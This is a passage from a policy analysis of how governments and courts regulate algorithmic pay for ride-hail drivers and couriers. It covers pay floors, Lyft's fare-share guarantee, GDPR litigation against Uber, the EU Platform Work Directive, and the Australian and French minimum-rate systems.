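Counting waiting time roughly halves couriers' hourly pay. Before tips, they averaged $30.12 per engaged hour after the cost of miles travelled in that time, but $15.98 per logged-in hour after all expenses. Pay per logged-in hour ranged from $12.09 at one company to $25.37 at another, mostly because waiting times differed.

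New York's drivers may gain more from a pay floor than Seattle's couriers did. The city has stopped issuing new ride-hail vehicle licences except for wheelchair-accessible cars, which limits entry, although people can still rent a licensed car. An and colleagues also cite a study of the 2019 driver floor by Koustas, Parrott and Reich, who found that a 10% rise in fares reduced trips by about 7%. Passengers spent more in total, so there was more money to divide. New York couriers also face limits on logging in. Limits on entry and logging in hurt the people they exclude, but without them a higher rate may attract so many workers that nobody earns more.

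### Lyft's guaranteed share

In February 2024 Lyft promised drivers in its major markets at least 70% of what their passengers paid each week, after external fees, and extended the promise nationwide three months later. Suppose a driver's passengers pay $1,000 in a week, including $200 in external fees (taxes and other charges that Lyft passes on). The driver must receive at least 70% of the remaining $800, or $560. If the week's trips paid only $520, Lyft adds $40. Lyft can still pay a low share of one fare and a high share of another, as long as the weekly total reaches 70%.

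At the same time, Lyft began showing drivers how much the passenger had paid for each ride, how much went to outside fees and how much Lyft kept. Previously, drivers had seen passengers' payments only as a weekly total.

Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, examined about 47 million rides in Los Angeles and two neighbouring markets. The new policy initially applied only in Los Angeles, but any driver who dropped off a passenger there came under it from then on, wherever they drove. The researchers compared these drivers with similar ones not yet covered. They estimate that the policy raised weekly hours by 8.6% to 33.3%, depending on the method. Drivers also completed more trips and earned more per hour and per trip, and the effect was larger for full-time drivers.

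Drivers came under the policy by completing a trip, so those already planning to work more that week were more likely to join, which makes the comparison difficult. The researchers tried several ways to correct for this, including comparing drivers who had worked just inside the Los Angeles boundary with others just outside it. The estimates varied widely, which suggests that they depend heavily on the choice of method.

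The hours are also incomplete. Li and colleagues counted only engaged time because Lyft's data did not show when drivers logged in. If drivers had waited longer between rides, measured hourly pay could have risen while pay per logged-in hour fell. This omission matters because in Seattle, more waiting cancelled the gain from higher pay per delivery.

Lyft supplied the data but did not pay the researchers. The guarantee and the disclosure began at the same time, so the comparison measures their joint effect. Li and colleagues try to separate the two effects by looking at which drivers responded most. Drivers who had been keeping a smaller share of fares responded most, which would make sense if they valued the guarantee, but they also had the most to learn from seeing the fares.

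Li and colleagues conclude that a platform's guarantee may be a viable substitute for a legal minimum. They argue that Lyft, its drivers and its passengers all gained, whereas a legal floor fixes drivers' pay but leaves the market to decide what passengers will pay. But the study did not compare the guarantee with a legal floor. The researchers' early results suggest that drivers who also worked for other apps responded most, and that the extra hours came partly from Lyft's competitors. If Uber made the same promise, much of that gain could disappear.

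A share of fares also does not stop fares from falling. If a passenger pays $15 after fees for the example trip, the 70% guarantee is worth $10.50, about a third of New York's minimum. Like the coalfields' sliding scales, the guarantee ties pay to a selling price that workers do not set. A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise, as Uber did with Californian drivers' power to choose their own surge multiplier.

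### Banning personalised pay

Floors and guaranteed shares still allow a platform to offer two drivers different sums for the same trip. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability*, Dubal proposes a ban that would stop this, but leaves several choices open. A broad version would forbid pay that software sets separately for each ride, which would rule out upfront pricing and surge for everyone. A narrower one would forbid only differences between workers, so a company could still change its rates by algorithm if it changed them for all. The law might ban bonuses or require companies to offer them equally. Teachout has suggested limiting the ban to companies with a controlling share of the market, which would cover Uber but not a small delivery app.

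Dubal doesn't think making drivers employees would solve the problem, because employers can also vary pay above the minimum wage and American law excludes some waiting time from paid hours. Dubal instead finds a precedent in the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which restricts price discrimination. Uber and Lyft have described drivers as customers for their technology, and Dubal argues that if they are, charging each driver differently violates the spirit of the Act.

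*From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by Wilneida Negrón, reports that proposals on personalised pay in several American states concentrate on bans and basic notice to workers. Negrón argues that regulators also need records of which data a system used, which rule it applied and who approved any change. The memo is mainly about payroll software in ordinary workplaces, but her argument is stronger for platforms, where even researchers with millions of trip records could not establish whether pay was personalised.

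The main objection to a ban is that it could put some drivers out of work. In the earlier example of 100 trips worth $20 each, 70 drivers would accept $10 and uniform pay leaves out the other 30, who need $14. A pay floor of $14 would bring them back.

| Rule | Trips | Platform earns | Drivers get above their minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised pay allowed | 100 | $880 | $0 |
| Personalised pay banned | 70 | $700 | $0 |
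| Floor of $14, with or without a ban | 100 | $600 | $280 |

With a $14 floor, the platform may not offer anyone less and has no reason to offer anyone more, so the floor alone removes personalised pay. This depends on setting the floor correctly. A $21 floor would eliminate all trips, and even a $14 floor would eliminate any trips worth only $12 to the platform.

A ban might also raise fares, because the platform would earn less from each trip and could try to recover the money from passengers. Kala found that upfront pricing lowered fares, which suggests that a broad ban that brought back the rate card could raise them. That finding is weak evidence about the effect of a narrower rule against using a driver's history to set pay, since nobody has shown that Uber does this.

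### What each rule leaves open

| Rule | Level of pay | Equal pay for the same task | Predictability | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's driver floor | Minimum includes average waiting | Offers can differ above the floor | Drivers can calculate the minimum, but not the offer | Public rule-making, for the minimum only |
| New York's courier floor | Minimum includes waiting | Pay can differ above the floor | Hourly minimum, but uncertain access to work | Public rule-making, for the minimum only |
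| Seattle's delivery floor | Waiting can cancel the gain | Offers can differ above the floor | Minimum known for each job | City enforces the minimum only |
| Lyft's guarantee | No minimum sum | Shares can differ above 70% | Weekly share known, but not the sum | Lyft sets the terms alone |
| Ban on personalised pay | No minimum | Same price, but matching may still favour some drivers | Pay can still change by the minute | Depends on records and a right to complain |

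A higher pay floor leaves less room for unequal pay. If competition would otherwise produce offers of $28 to $36 for the example trip, New York's minimum of $30.05 removes the lowest offers but still allows a gap of almost $6 between two drivers. Raising the floor to $34 would reduce the gap to $2, but some trips might be lost because passengers wouldn't pay enough to cover it.

Workers covered by the floors can also complain to a regulator. New York's Commission has a Driver Protection Unit that investigates pay, and Seattle's Office of Labor Standards (2026) announced a settlement in May 2026 with Dlivrd, a delivery company it had investigated for alleged violations of the city's rules. Both agencies can compare a payment with a published minimum. But a New York driver who receives $31 for a trip that Uber would have offered a colleague for $36 has no claim if $31 meets the minimum, and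 has no way to find out about the higher offer.

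## Data access claims and rights to human review, 2018 to December 2026

Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right to ask a company what personal data it holds about them and how its software uses that data. British Uber drivers have relied on this right in Dutch courts, because Uber's European company is based in Amsterdam. The EU's Platform Work Directive adds rights designed for people who work through apps. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and most missed the deadline.

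### What data protection law offers a driver

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them. They can also ask about the logic behind any automated decisions the company makes with that data. The answer must give them enough information to challenge the result (Fortune, 2020).

Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may still make them if a contract requires it, a law permits it, or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

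A London driver may suspect that £14 for the example trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes was less than other drivers would have received. An Article 15 request should produce Uber's record of the trip, along with the driver's location, ratings and responses to past offers. It will not show what Uber offered a colleague, because that is the colleague's data, so the Oxford study of British drivers had to pool the files of 258 people.

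To use Article 22, the driver would have to show that the price had a significant effect. A £2 shortfall on one trip is hardly significant, but over 130 trips a month, the average in Kala's American data, it adds up to £260. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether a court considers each price separately or all of them together.

### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

In July 2020 a group of British drivers, backed by the App Drivers and Couriers Union, sued Uber in Amsterdam. According to Fortune, they wanted records that the union said Uber was withholding, including notes that staff attached to drivers' profiles and tags for qualities such as professionalism and navigation skills. Other drivers challenged Uber's closure of their accounts, and a third group sued Ola, an Indian ride-hail company, for the data it held on them.

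All Global News' *Uber 'Robo-Firing' Case Dismissed, Ola Faces Algorithmic Deduction Inquiry* reports that in the first rulings, in 2021, the court rejected the Uber drivers' claim over closed accounts and told drivers to be more specific about the data they wanted. But it ordered Ola to explain the criteria its software used for penalties and deductions.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal went much further on 4 April 2023. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the court found that assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, scoring the probability of fraud, and closing accounts on suspicion of fraud all met the legal test for automated decision-making. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that the Uber drivers had asked specifically about upfront pricing. The court ordered Uber to explain how it used their personal data and profiling to set pay. Ola's drivers had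 asked about an "earning profile" and how the company distributed trips, according to WageIndicator.

Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the account closures, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found the review little more than a formality. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that trade secrets did not excuse a company from giving information relevant to explaining an algorithm's decision. In a 2025 credit-scoring case, C-203/22, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. It also held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

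In the Dutch legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) notes that the appeal court granted most of the drivers' requests for information. Metikoš expects the rulings to have major consequences for the right to an explanation. The rulings did not settle whether Uber's prices were lawful or fair.

In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not properly explained its decision to dismiss two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000, equal to 146 days of delay at €4,000 a day. Uber had argued that it should not have to give the workers more information, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*. The union, ADCU, says the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately holding information back to protect its business interests. Those penalties concerned dismissals, and Uber's published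 lists of the inputs to pay still leave out how much each input counts.

### Fines for everything except pay

Drivers can also complain to a regulator, which is free but can take years. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The French data protection regulator, CNIL, passed the complaint to its Dutch counterpart because Uber's main European office is in the Netherlands. CNIL's notice *Automated decisions* (2026) lists three resulting fines.

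| Date | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | €10 million | Failure to inform drivers properly |
| July 2024 | €290 million | Transfers of drivers' data outside the EU |
| August 2026 | €824.99 million | Automated closure of drivers' accounts |

The smallest fine is the most relevant to contesting a rate. In *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that Uber had answered drivers' data requests in a form that was not easily accessible and had provided guidance notes only in English. A Polish or French driver who did not read English could have received every file the law required and understood little of it.

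The 2026 fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after Meta's €1.2 billion fine, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber says it will appeal. The regulator found that Uber suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and suspended or removed those with low ratings, without any human involvement. Uber's software presumably sets individual trip prices without human involvement too, since it does so within seconds. But the ruling on accounts does not settle whether Article 22 covers pay, because losing an account stops a driver's earnings altogether, while a low offer costs a few pounds.

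### The claim against the pay algorithm itself

In November 2025, Worker Info Exchange's international arm, WIE International, sent Uber a formal demand to stop using dynamic pay, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's letter *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025). By early September 2026, WIE International had filed a collective action against Uber in Amsterdam. The official extract of its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, defines the group as anyone who has driven at least one Uber trip since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the UK. That covers about 241,000 drivers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*.

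WIE International mainly alleges that Uber's software sets pay and allocates trips with no human involvement, which Article 22 forbids unless an exception applies. It also claims that Uber had no legal basis for training its algorithms on drivers' data, and that Uber sent the data to the United States without proper safeguards between August 2021 and November 2023. It wants the court to stop the automated decisions and the training, make Uber destroy the data it used for them, and award compensation.

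Under Article 22, the drivers need to show that software alone decided their pay using their personal data, and that this significantly affected them. They need not prove that Uber offers less to people who accept low fares, so the claim avoids the problem that defeated earlier attempts to detect personalised pay. The 2023 appeal ruling treated price calculation as an automated decision of this kind, but only to establish what Uber had to explain.

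Uber rejects the allegations and has again denied that it personalises pay. It also defends dynamic pricing as a way to pay more for unattractive trips, but that alone would not qualify it for an exception to Article 22.

A win on Article 22 might not bring back the rate card. Uber could try to keep its formula by adding a human review or asking drivers to consent. The review would make little difference to drivers if the reviewer had no standard for judging prices. Consent would be a weak basis, because the preamble to the Platform Work Directive states that platform workers often cannot refuse it freely.

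Compensation requires proof of loss. The consultancy Oxera made provisional estimates for WIE International from drivers' trip data, and Richardson gives the hourly figures.

| | Netherlands | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers in the data whose hourly pay fell | 48% | 66.7% |
| Average loss among those drivers, per year | €7,508 | £5,337 |
| Average loss among those drivers, per hour, in real terms | €7.15 | £3.44 |

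The averages cover only drivers who lost money. If 50 drivers lose €2 an hour and another 50 gain €2, the average loss among the losers is €2, even though the group as a whole has lost nothing. Slightly more than half of the drivers in the Dutch data did not lose money, which weakens any argument that dynamic pay harmed drivers in general. Those who did lose could still have a claim. They would have to show what Uber would have paid them under the old system, and the Oxford researchers could not separate the effect of the new formula from that of longer waits.

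A decision is far off. According to Legal 500, a guide for lawyers, a Dutch collective action first pauses for three months so that other organisations can file similar claims. The court then rules on preliminary issues, such as its own jurisdiction, before it considers the merits.

Drivers pay nothing upfront under WIE International's *Participation Agreement*. An outside funder, Innsworth Capital, covers the legal costs. If the case succeeds, the funder recovers its costs and may also take up to 25% of a driver's compensation, or up to 22.5% from a union member. WIE International will ask for Uber to pay these sums, but drivers must pay them if Uber doesn't. The agreement lets drivers with modest claims sue a large company, but WIE International alone decides the strategy and whether to settle.

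### What the Platform Work Directive says about pay

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires the law to presume that someone is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The presumption applies only to the period from 2 December 2026. An employee gains the ordinary rights to a minimum wage and sick pay. But most of the directive's rules on algorithms also protect self-employed people, because those rules concern personal data.

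The directive's rules cover "automated decision-making systems", and Article 2 lists earnings, "including the pricing of individual assignments", among the things such systems decide. The definition includes systems that only support a human decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that software makes alone. A platform therefore cannot avoid the directive by having an employee approve the software's prices.

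Article 7 bars platforms from using these systems to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to infer characteristics such as health, migration status or trade union membership. A platform could not lawfully infer that a courier is ill or undocumented and offer less pay as a result. But the article does not mention acceptance rates or working hours, so it would not by itself stop a platform from using them to estimate the lowest pay a driver would accept.

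Under Article 9, platforms must tell workers in writing which categories of data and main parameters their systems use, how much each parameter matters, and how a worker's own data or behaviour influences decisions. They must do this by the first working day, before any change that affects working conditions, and whenever a worker asks. Uber's published lists would not meet this standard. A truthful disclosure would also tell drivers whether refusing offers affects their pay. A platform that gave a false answer would risk a fine up to the GDPR maximum, which for a large company is 4% of worldwide turnover.

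Article 9 has no exception for trade secrets, but it does not require platforms to disclose the formula itself. A driver might learn that the distance to the pick-up counts for more than the destination and still be unable to calculate what the example trip should pay. The article also entitles workers to free tools for moving their work data to a third party. With such tools, Shipt's workers would not have had to copy figures out of screenshots.

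Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate the effects of individual automated decisions, including on equal treatment, at least every two years, and to involve workers' representatives. The staff who carry out these evaluations must have the authority to override the software. Only a human may suspend or close an account or make an equally harmful decision, but the software may still set prices.

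Article 11 gives people the right to an explanation of "any decision" that such a system takes or supports, and to a contact person who can discuss the reasons. They can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the person's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

### Does the right to review cover the price of one trip?

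Platforms must give written reasons without being asked only for certain serious decisions, such as closing an account, refusing to pay for finished work, or changing an essential aspect of the contract. Switching from a rate card to an undisclosed formula would arguably be a change of that last kind, but setting the price of a single trip would not.

The right to request an explanation is broader. A driver should be able to ask why the example trip paid €14, because the definition explicitly includes the pricing of individual assignments and Article 11 applies to any decision by a system that meets the definition. The right to review covers "the decisions referred to" in the same paragraph, which on a plain reading include that price.

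The broader reading, which includes small pay decisions, is more convincing, though national courts have yet to settle the question. The definition refers to decisions that "significantly affect" workers. The word "significantly" describes what the system does, and a system that sets a driver's whole income clearly meets that test. A platform could argue for a narrower reading because a difference of €2 may not significantly affect a worker. The directive's preamble also mentions the review of "significant decisions", as did the European Commission on deadline day, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

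How much a driver gains from a review under Article 11 depends on whether the price infringed a right. In labour law terms, the article helps with rights disputes, not interests disputes. Suppose a driver in Tallinn asks about a €14 offer and the platform replies that demand was low. If the platform paid the €14 and the sum met any applicable minimum wage, it has probably infringed no right and has nothing to correct. The outcome would be different if the platform had promised extra pay for delays and not paid it, or if the formula had discriminated unlawfully. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna that Deliveroo's software had unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts if they missed work, even when they were sick or on strike.

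The deadlines are also poorly aligned. A platform must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of making it, but has two weeks from the worker's request to answer. If the driver receives the price on 1 March and asks for a review on 10 March, the correction is due by 15 March and the reply by 24 March. The platform could therefore miss the correction deadline before its reply is due.

| Provision | Does it cover the price of one trip? | Does it protect the self-employed? |
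|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of main parameters | Covers the system that sets the price | Yes |
| Evaluation every two years | Covers effects on workers, not each price | Yes |
| Decision by a human | No | Yes |
| Explanation on request | Yes | Yes, except business users |
| Written reasons without a request | No, unless the platform refuses to pay | Yes, except business users |
| Review within two weeks | Probably | Yes, except business users |
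| Consultation and a paid expert | Only changes to the system | No |

The exception applies to business users, a term from an EU regulation on online marketplaces for people who offer goods or services to consumers through a platform in a professional capacity. They rely instead on that regulation, which provides for complaint procedures and disclosure about rankings (Wang, 2026, *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*). In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to classify all Uber drivers as employees (Eurofound, 2026). Drivers whom a court considers genuine entrepreneurs may therefore have to argue about whether they are also business users before they can demand an explanation of their pay.

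### Experts, evidence and representatives

Platforms must consult employees' representatives before introducing a new system or substantially changing an existing one. The representatives can choose an expert to help them, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. This partly restores a feature of the cotton trade, where the spinners' union had its own specialist to check the employer's figures. But the cotton experts could agree an adjustment to a price, while the platform workers' expert only helps the representatives form an opinion, which the platform can disregard.

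Representatives of the self-employed can obtain the same detailed account of the system and request reviews for individuals, but they have no right to be consulted or to have the platform pay for an expert. A small drivers' union would therefore have to find its own statistician.

Under the directive, a judge in a case about these rights must be able to order a platform to disclose any relevant evidence it holds, including confidential material, and to protect that material from wider release. Unions and other organisations with a legitimate interest can bring cases on behalf of several workers, which matters because few workers would sue alone over €2. Member states must also protect workers from retaliation for complaining.

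### After the deadline of 2 December 2026

All but four of the 27 member states missed the deadline, according to Stawiska's EUobserver article *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (2026). Haász (2026), summarising EUobserver's count for a Hungarian news site, names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch had listed all of these except Lithuania.

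About ten other countries had finished consulting unions and employers or had published work plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into effect. France had said it would be late, and eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

Haász's summary covers employment status and disclosure, but not how the four national laws treat pay. Since the directive sets minimum standards, all four should include the pricing of individual assignments in their definition. The directive allows them to go further, for instance by setting minimum rates, but does not require it.

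In the other 23 countries, a driver generally cannot enforce the directive against a company such as Uber until national law includes it. A Berlin driver who wants to know why a trip paid €14 still has to rely on the GDPR. The Commission usually responds to a missed deadline with a letter of formal notice, which gives the government two months to reply. It sent such letters over several other directives in September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026).

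The Court of Justice can eventually fine countries that delay. Simet and Bacciarelli point to the €34 million Germany had to pay for its delay over a directive on whistleblowers. That is a small sum for a large country that wants to postpone an unpopular law. According to Stawiska, unions also warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws as they introduce the new rules, although the directive forbids using it to justify reducing protection.

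### California and the ILO convention

Governments outside Europe have also been more willing to regulate automated dismissal than automated pay. In September 2026, California passed a law that bans employers from relying on AI to decide to fire someone, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Another law bans the use of biometric data to predict workers' emotions. As ABC News describes them, neither law would let a driver challenge a low offer. Both apply to employers, but Uber and Lyft treat their drivers as contractors.

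Dismissal is easier to regulate than pay because it happens on a known date to a known worker, and rarely enough for a person to consider each case. A platform that makes thousands of pay offers an hour could not have a person consider each one, so a rule modelled on dismissal would either be unworkable or produce the token reviews that the Amsterdam judges rejected.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted a convention on platform work in June 2026. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and Wang reports that none had by early November. Simet and Bacciarelli want governments to ratify it as a minimum standard for gig workers worldwide.

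### Explanations without evidence

Critics of these laws argue that an explanation is of little use to someone who cannot check it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a person who learns that their risk score was 0.73. They know why the company refused them, but they can't verify the score, compare it with other people's or find out what would have changed it. A driver who learns that they earned €14 for a trip because of "low demand" is in the same position.

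Stewart distinguishes five ways a challenge can fail. People may not know the reason for a decision, or may have no evidence to test it. They may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or the reviewing body may have no standard for deciding who is right. They may also win and see nothing change. Article 11 gives a driver a reason, a review and a remedy, but the platform reviews its own decision and no law defines a correct price.

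Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in areas such as hiring, credit and housing, from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025, to see how much evidence matters. Of the 120 cases that had ended, claimants won or secured a substantial settlement in 101 of the 109 where they had at least partial access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none.

The gap in success rates between claimants with and without access to evidence is less impressive than it looks, as Stewart partly acknowledges. People with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence, and lawyers tend to avoid hopeless cases. Stewart coded the cases alone, and counted borderline claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable allegation. Being able to make one is also a sign of a good case, so some of the link between evidence and success comes from the definition.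 Another 17 cases without access were still in progress, and if all of them succeeded, the success rate for that group would rise from 9% to 64%.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtained $365,000 from iTutorGroup in 2023 because it could compare results across applicants and show that the company's software had filtered out older ones. A single rejected applicant could not have known this. Similarly, a driver who receives a full explanation of one price still needs data on other drivers' offers to show unequal pay.

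American drivers usually have less access to evidence than that agency does. Many platform contracts send disputes to private arbitration, where each worker brings a separate claim and the result sets no precedent. Stewart notes that confidential arbitrations may be missing from the collection, so it may overstate how often such challenges succeed.

Stewart proposes letting people test a system by changing its inputs. For the example trip, a driver could ask the platform to recalculate the offer for the same place, time and demand, but with a rejection rate of 40% instead of 5%. If the offer is €14 both times, refusing work made no difference to it. If it rises to €16, the driver has evidence of personalised pay. Volunteers' trip records and side-by-side comparisons of phones have not been able to provide this evidence. The platform would not have to reveal its formula.

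Platforms have reason to be cautious, because a rival that could run enough tests might reconstruct the formula, and drivers might learn how to trigger higher offers. Wang points out that the EU's rules for online marketplaces already let companies withhold details that would help people game their rankings. Limiting the number of tests would remove much of this risk, as would having an independent expert, like the iron trade's sworn accountant, run them.

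The tests would also have to run on the software that set the original price, using the conditions at that moment. A platform that changes its formula often, or keeps no record of demand at a given minute, could not recalculate an old offer. The directive requires platforms to disclose and explain their systems, but no article requires them to keep a record of each offer that others could check.

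Matching is even harder to challenge, because a driver the software passes over for a trip has no particular decision to ask about. The directive's preamble describes a right to an explanation for "the lack of a decision or a set of decisions", which would let a driver ask about a month with few trip offers. But Article 11, which is binding, mentions only decisions.

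## Bodies that bargain or rule on platform rates, 2021 to 2026

The European directive lets a driver ask why a trip paid €14, but it doesn't put anyone in charge of setting rates. Australia now has a tribunal that can set minimum rates for delivery apps. In France, Massachusetts and California, drivers' organisations can negotiate pay for a whole industry under a public authority's supervision. Chinese officials press platforms to consult couriers about the software.

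### Australia's minimum standards orders

In February 2024 the Australian Parliament let the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, set minimum standards for "employee-like" platform workers, who are legally contractors. According to Riley (2026) in *New Rules for Fair Work in the Gig Economy*, workers qualify if they meet at least two of three conditions: little bargaining power, pay below the minimum for an employee doing the same work, and little authority over how they do it.

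A minimum standards order can cover pay, deductions, costs, insurance, record-keeping and representation. It cannot set overtime rates or rosters, or turn contractors into employees. According to Mondaq's *Fair Work Commission to set minimum standards for road transport contractors*, the Commission may order pay for the time between jobs only where appropriate.

Riley defends the separate category by arguing that ordinary employment rules would make the work unaffordable. The legal minimum for employed couriers is A$51.30 an hour for weekend and late-evening work, and employers must pay for at least four hours on a weekend shift. A rider hired for one busy hour on a Saturday evening would therefore cost A$205.20. But an employer would keep the rider on for the full four hours, and at three deliveries an hour, each delivery would cost A$17.10 in wages, which is still a lot to add to the price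 of a pizza. Riley also cites a union survey in which only 47.6% of gig workers wanted to be employees.

The Transport Workers' Union applied for a minimum standards order covering food delivery in September 2024. The case went to an expert panel made up of a vice president of the Fair Work Commission and three commissioners (FairWork Mate, *Application by Transport Workers’ Union of Australia*, 2025). In November 2025 the union agreed on a draft with Uber Eats and DoorDash, which together hold 70% of the market, according to The New Daily (2025). The panel heard evidence in May 2026, published its own draft in July and invited comments for three weeks. It made the order with minor changes on 11 August (Fair Work Commission, *Minimum standards order and decision made*, 2026). The order took effect on 17 August. The Straits Times' *Australia sets ‘world-leading’ minimum pay and insurance rules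 for gig delivery workers* (2026) reports that about 250,000 workers should benefit.

### What the Australian order guarantees

The order sets a minimum of $31.30 an hour for couriers on bicycles, $31.50 for those on motorcycles and $32 for those in cars. Each rate rises by 50 cents in January 2027. The Fair Work Ombudsman's *Rules in the on-demand delivery order* gives the example of a driver who spends 9 hours on grocery deliveries and receives $270. Her minimum is 9 × $32 = $288, so the platform owes her another $18.

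These rates apply only to engaged time. In another of the Ombudsman's examples, a courier logs in for 2 hours 45 minutes and spends 1 hour 30 minutes of that on deliveries. If he drives a car, his minimum pay is $48, or $17.45 for each logged-in hour.

| Share of logged-in time spent on deliveries | Car driver's minimum per logged-in hour |
|---|---|
| 80% | $25.60 |
| 55%, as in the Ombudsman's example | $17.45 |
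| 40% | $12.80 |

Couriers must be busy about 80% of the time to match the basic daytime employee rate of $25.65 an hour, and they pay for their vehicles and fuel out of their earnings. Riley points out that a casual fast-food worker earns at least $33.19 an hour, and $39.83 at weekends, without providing a vehicle.

The platform can also average pay over as many as 21 days. A courier who gets $10 for one half-hour delivery and $22 for the next has earned exactly the minimum for the hour, so the platform owes nothing more for the first. The platform can set any price for an individual job, and can pay different couriers different rates, as long as each courier's total reaches the minimum.

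The Commission did not require platforms to disclose their algorithms. The Transport Workers' Union of Australia's *Draft Minimum Standards Order for the on-demand delivery sector* (2025), which the union agreed with the two companies, had two clauses excusing platforms from doing so, and the Ombudsman's guide to the final order lists no duty to disclose them. Platforms must consult workers about significant changes, but none of the guide's examples, such as leaving a market or requiring a different type of vehicle, concerns pay. Under the agreed draft, delegates, union officials and managers meet in a feedback forum four times a year. The platform must respond to the feedback but need not act on it.

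Platforms must show couriers a job's estimated minimum fee and how long it should take before they accept it. A fee of $9 for 20 minutes is $27 an hour, so a courier can tell that the job pays less than the minimum rate. Platforms must also keep pay and time records for each earnings period for seven years and give copies to workers who ask. Those records cover totals, so they cannot show whether two couriers received different offers for the same job.

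Disputes will probably be about which minutes the platform counts. It can leave out time when a courier delays a collection or takes an unreasonable route. In one of the Ombudsman's examples, a driver loses 10 minutes because of a personal phone call. The agreed draft required the platform to send two warnings before leaving out time, each with the information behind the accusation, so that the courier could respond.

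A courier who disagrees with a payment must first use the platform's own complaints process. The Commission can then mediate or recommend an answer, but under the draft its recommendations are not binding and it can arbitrate only if both sides agree. It therefore has less power over a single courier's rights dispute than over an interests dispute, which it can settle by imposing a minimum on a whole industry. Fair Work Ombudsman's *Minimum standards for on-demand delivery workers* explains the other route, in which the Ombudsman enforces the order and courts can penalise a company that breaks it.

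Uber's passenger drivers in Australia do not have a minimum yet. The Transport Workers' Union applied for one in December 2025, and FairWork Mate's *Application by Transport Workers' Union of Australia (179V)* (2026) dates the first conference to 13 August 2026, with more due by December. Setting standards for parcel delivery has taken longer than for food delivery. According to Australian Industry Group's *Update on TWU application for a road transport minimum standards order*, the Commission broke off a hearing on parcel contractors in August after the union and an employers' group filed a new proposal. The food delivery order is interim, and the Commission will review that order if it publishes a draft for parcels.

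### France: sector agreements and a chosen minimum

France's platform work authority, ARPE, organises talks between associations of platforms and organisations of self-employed drivers and couriers. When the two sides sign an agreement, ARPE checks that it is lawful and can then extend it to every platform and worker in the sector. Unlike the Australian panel, ARPE cannot write the terms itself.

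France's first agreement on ride-hailing drivers' pay came in January 2023 and set a minimum of €7.65 per ride, after Uber's commission. CMS's *Dialogue social dans le secteur des VTC* puts this at 27% above the lowest rate on the market. According to the International Organisation of Employers' *France signed an agreement between French ride-hailing platforms and drivers organisations*, four drivers' organisations signed and three refused. The three wanted a minimum per hour or per kilometre that also paid for the drive to the passenger.

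A flat minimum helps only on short trips. If the driver takes 5 minutes to reach the passenger and the ride takes 10 minutes, €7.65 works out to €30.60 per engaged hour. For the example trip, with 6 minutes to the pick-up and a 30-minute ride, it works out to €12.75.

Couriers' organisations won an hourly minimum for activity time in 2023, and a later amendment raised it. But couriers' income at Deliveroo, Stuart and Uber Eats fell by 10% between 2023 and 2024, according to the authority's own figures, reported in mind's *France*. Income can still fall under such a minimum if couriers get fewer orders, though the 10% figure alone does not show that this was the cause.

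A third agreement, signed in December 2023, requires each platform to let drivers choose their own minimum pay per kilometre. The platform then gives priority to offers that meet it. The example trip is about 12 kilometres, so if a driver chooses €1.20, Uber would have to offer at least €14.40 to meet that minimum.

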